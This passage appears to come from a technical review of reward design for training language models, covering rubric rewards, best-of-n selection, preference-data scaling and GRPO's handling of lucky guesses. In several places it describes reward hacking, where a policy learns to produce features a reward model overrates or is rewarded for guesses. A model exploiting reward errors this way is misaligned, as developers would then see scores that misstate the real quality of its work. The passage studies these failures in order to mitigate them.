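Their remedy replaces the usual reward model with a rubric for each prompt, a list of yes-or-no criteria with weights from 1 to 3. GPT-4.1 writes the rubric, GPT-4.1-mini checks a response against it, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets. GPT-4.1 then compares two strong responses and adds criteria that distinguish them. In one medical example, two answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro tied at 18 out of 20. After GPT-4.1 added criteria, including one for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, the answers scored 25 and 22 out of 27.

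Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base using GRPO with groups of 16. The next table shows their results on medical questions. The win rate is the share of comparisons the trained model won against Qwen3-8B, and HealthBench is a benchmark with criteria written by experts. "Good" responses came from a weaker Gemini model, "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and "diverse" ones from 16 leading models.

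| Source of the reward | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on the policy's own responses | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Reward model trained on Gemini 2.5 Pro responses | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Reward model trained on both | 30.7% | 0.303 |
| Initial rubric | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Rubric refined with one good pair | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| Rubric refined with one great pair | 26.5% | 0.316 |
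| Rubric refined with four great pairs | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Rubric refined with four great and diverse pairs | 34.4% | 0.351 |

The most refined rubrics also raised the win rate from 31.3% to 39.7% on general prompts and from 37.2% to 49.6% in finance. In longer runs, models trained with the initial rubrics peaked early and then got worse. The refined rubrics delayed this decline but did not prevent it.

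The win rates are somewhat biased towards the rubrics, because GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the comparisons. HealthBench is more independent and shows the same order among the refined rubrics. The proposed explanation has weaker support. On pairs of strong responses, the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's preference 40.3% of the time before refinement and 47.9% after refinement with diverse pairs. Ties counted as errors, so these figures can't be compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss. Rubrics refined with four great pairs, without the extra diversity, reached 49.2% but produced worse trained models, so accuracy on strong responses isn't the only thing that matters.

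### A contest between correct and incorrect responses

Yano and colleagues, who model the scores of correct and incorrect responses as two separate distributions, ask when a reward model's favourite among n responses is correct. This happens if the highest correct score beats the highest incorrect one. Going from one response to two helps if a correct response usually outscores an incorrect one. For Gaussian scores, the means determine the early trend and the standard deviations determine the eventual one:

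| Higher mean | Larger standard deviation | Accuracy as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Rises towards 100% |
| Incorrect | Correct | Falls, then rises towards 100% |
| Correct | Incorrect | Rises, then falls towards 0% |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | Falls towards 0% |

More samples eventually make results worse in the third case, which Yano and colleagues call reward hacking. With means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w for correct and incorrect responses, they estimate that the highest incorrect score catches up at about

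n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

Suppose half of all responses are correct, and scores have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct responses, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 for incorrect ones. The formula gives n* = 90. Numerical integration gives an accuracy of 50% with one response, 87% with ten, 78% with 100 and 51% with 1,000. Here n* is a rough guide to the scale of the problem, and the best number of responses is much smaller. It is also very sensitive to the gap between the means, rising from 90 to about 3,000 when the gap increases from 3 to 4.

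Their main experiment used six reward models to score 10,000 stored responses for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and model, in mathematics and programming. Correct responses had the higher average score in 89% of cases. In 71% of cases, incorrect responses also had the larger score variance, which is the condition for accuracy to eventually decline. But the decline often starts only beyond any realistic sample size. With Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 reward model, overall accuracy rose from 33.5% with 32 responses to 39.5% with 8,192, but accuracy on the problems classified as reward hacking fell from 15.7% to 4.9%.

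Yano and colleagues also propose a stopping rule that needs no correctness labels. It fits two Gaussians to the scores so far, treats the one with the higher mean as the scores of correct responses, and stops once the number of responses reaches the estimated n*. With the same reward model and a limit of 8,192 responses, the rule saved 28% of the samples and raised accuracy on the reward-hacking problems to 8.6%, but overall accuracy hardly changed.

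These experiments select responses from a fixed policy without training it. When the highest-scoring responses are incorrect, the harm is probably greater in training, because an estimator that targets the best of 512 would reinforce those responses and make them more common. For a prompt of the third type, targeting the best of 8 or 16 could produce a better policy than targeting the best of 512, even for users who draw 512 responses.

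### How much preference data a higher target needs

A developer can also try to improve the reward model with more comparisons between responses. Aouad and colleagues derived how far this helps. If M is the number of comparisons, K the KL divergence from the initial policy and σ the standard deviation of true rewards, the gain in true reward is at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p here is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Until K reaches the logarithm, stronger optimisation can raise the limit. Beyond that point, the data are the limit, and further optimisation mainly exploits errors.

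To test this, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for true quality and trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its preference comparisons. They then used each small model to select the best of up to 8,192 responses, and recorded the highest true reward reached at any sample size. With a 0.6-billion-parameter reward model, a straight line in √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, fitted this peak with an R² of 0.992. A line in log M fitted almost as well, at 0.990, while √M and M reached only 0.803 and 0.571. These fits show that returns diminish sharply, but they hardly distinguish √log M from log M. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%, and doubling the data again would add less than 3%.

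For best-of-N selection, K is roughly log N − 1, so keeping K in step with log M lets N grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. Moving a training target from the best of 128 to the best of 512 would require about four times as much preference data.

### Lucky guesses and rare successes

Pass/fail rewards can be misleading too, because a response can reach the right answer by luck. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, point out that a lone success gets standardised GRPO's largest advantage, 3.87 in a group of 16, whether the model solved the problem or guessed. If reasoning succeeds with probability p_r and a guess is right with probability p_g, the success rate is

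p = p_r + (1 − p_r) p_g.

On a four-choice question with p_r = 5%, the success rate is 29%, and reasoning accounts for only 17% of successes. Wang and colleagues expect the same problem with search agents, which can reach a correct answer through pointless searches, and with short-answer mathematics problems. In their training set of about 7,400 problems, 56% had answers of a kind they consider guessable.

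They overstate the mathematics case. Always answering "2" would be right 2.7% of the time. The ten most common answers together cover 20.6% of problems, so picking one of them at random would be right only about 2% of the time, not 20.6% as they report. Guessable answers are also most common among the easiest problems, where a lone success is least likely. Even on a four-choice question, a policy that only guesses produces exactly one success in 5% of groups of 16.

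Unlucky guesses get negative advantages, which can offset the large advantage a lucky guess receives. Training favours guessing overall if guesses succeed more often than the model's attempts at reasoning. Guessing then has the higher expected reward, so changing the size of the advantages cannot fully solve the problem.

Their correction, SignBalance, gives every success an advantage of c and every failure −c times the ratio of successes to failures. With c = 1 and one success in 16, the success gets 1 and each failure −0.07, both about a quarter of their size under standardised GRPO. If the program counts successes within each group, the update is the share of successes times the difference between the average gradients of successes and failures. In large groups, SignBalance therefore weights a prompt with success rate p by 1/(1 − p), which is 1.01 at a success rate of 1% and 10 at 90%.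 MaxRL's weight of 1/p favours hard prompts instead.

| Test | GRPO | SignBalance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5-billion-parameter model, average of eight benchmarks | 34.2% | 36.6% |
| – AQuA, multiple choice | 29.5% | 35.4% |
| – SAT-Math | 65.6% | 71.9% |
| – MATH-500, open answers | 56.6% | 53.6% |
| 3-billion-parameter model, average of eight benchmarks | 42.8% | 43.8% |

The gains on multiple choice and the loss on MATH-500 fit the diagnosis, but some of the differences are small. The SAT-Math percentages are all multiples of 1/64, so if the test had 64 questions, the gain was four questions. DAPO, which doesn't address guessing, averaged 36.3% on the smaller model. A 7-billion-parameter search agent trained with SignBalance averaged 37.8% across six benchmarks, compared with 36.0% for an existing GRPO-trained agent, and about 70% of that gain came from one benchmark. Wang and colleagues acknowledge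 that they did not measure how much reasoning improved.

He, Fried and Welleck made the opposite criticism of GRPO in theorem proving, where it reinforced common proofs and neglected rare ones. Both criticisms can be right because they concern different checkers. A rare correct answer to a four-choice question is usually luck, but a model cannot guess a long proof that passes the checker, so a rare success there deserves extra weight.

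The share of passes that are genuine depends on how the true success rate compares with the false-pass rate. Suppose a checker wrongly passes 1% of bad responses. If the policy solves a problem 10% of the time, 92% of the passes are genuine. At a true success rate of 1%, this share falls to 50%, and at 0.1% it falls to 9%. With groups of unlimited size, MaxRL would give these three prompts weights of 9, 50 and 91, so the prompt with the least trustworthy passes would have the most influence.

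### Reliable checkers and learned reward models

A proof checker comes closest to a reward without errors. If the formal statement matches the intended theorem, a developer can give rare successes as much weight as the variance of the gradient allows. MaxRL and a large k suit this case.

Random errors in measured running times are fairly easy to reduce. Averaging four independent measurements halves the standard deviation of the error. In the Gaussian table, reducing the error from 2 to 1 raises the true quality of the best of 128 from 1.16 to 1.83. Selection concentrates errors at the top, so repeating only the highest measurements in each group saves time. The new measurements should replace the old ones, which are biased upwards. Hu and Tang similarly removed the average bias from their reported gains by scoring the first and last instructions on 64 questions not used in the selection,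 although single estimates were still off by about 6 points. Repeated timing doesn't show whether a fast program is correct, so the extreme cases also need tests that were not part of the reward.

Rescoring a response doesn't help with a learned reward model, because the model usually makes the same error each time. The policy can learn which features the model overrates and produce them more often, so an error that was rare before training can become common. A second, independently trained model can catch some of these errors, which is why Li and colleagues had another model judge TEA's best responses. It is also more useful to limit the influence of a single score here than with a proof checker, for example through a bounded reward, the √(G − 1) ceiling of standardised GRPO or a moderate k. These limits also weaken the signal from genuinely excellent responses, so a developer should relax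 them only as far as the reward model can rank the best responses correctly.
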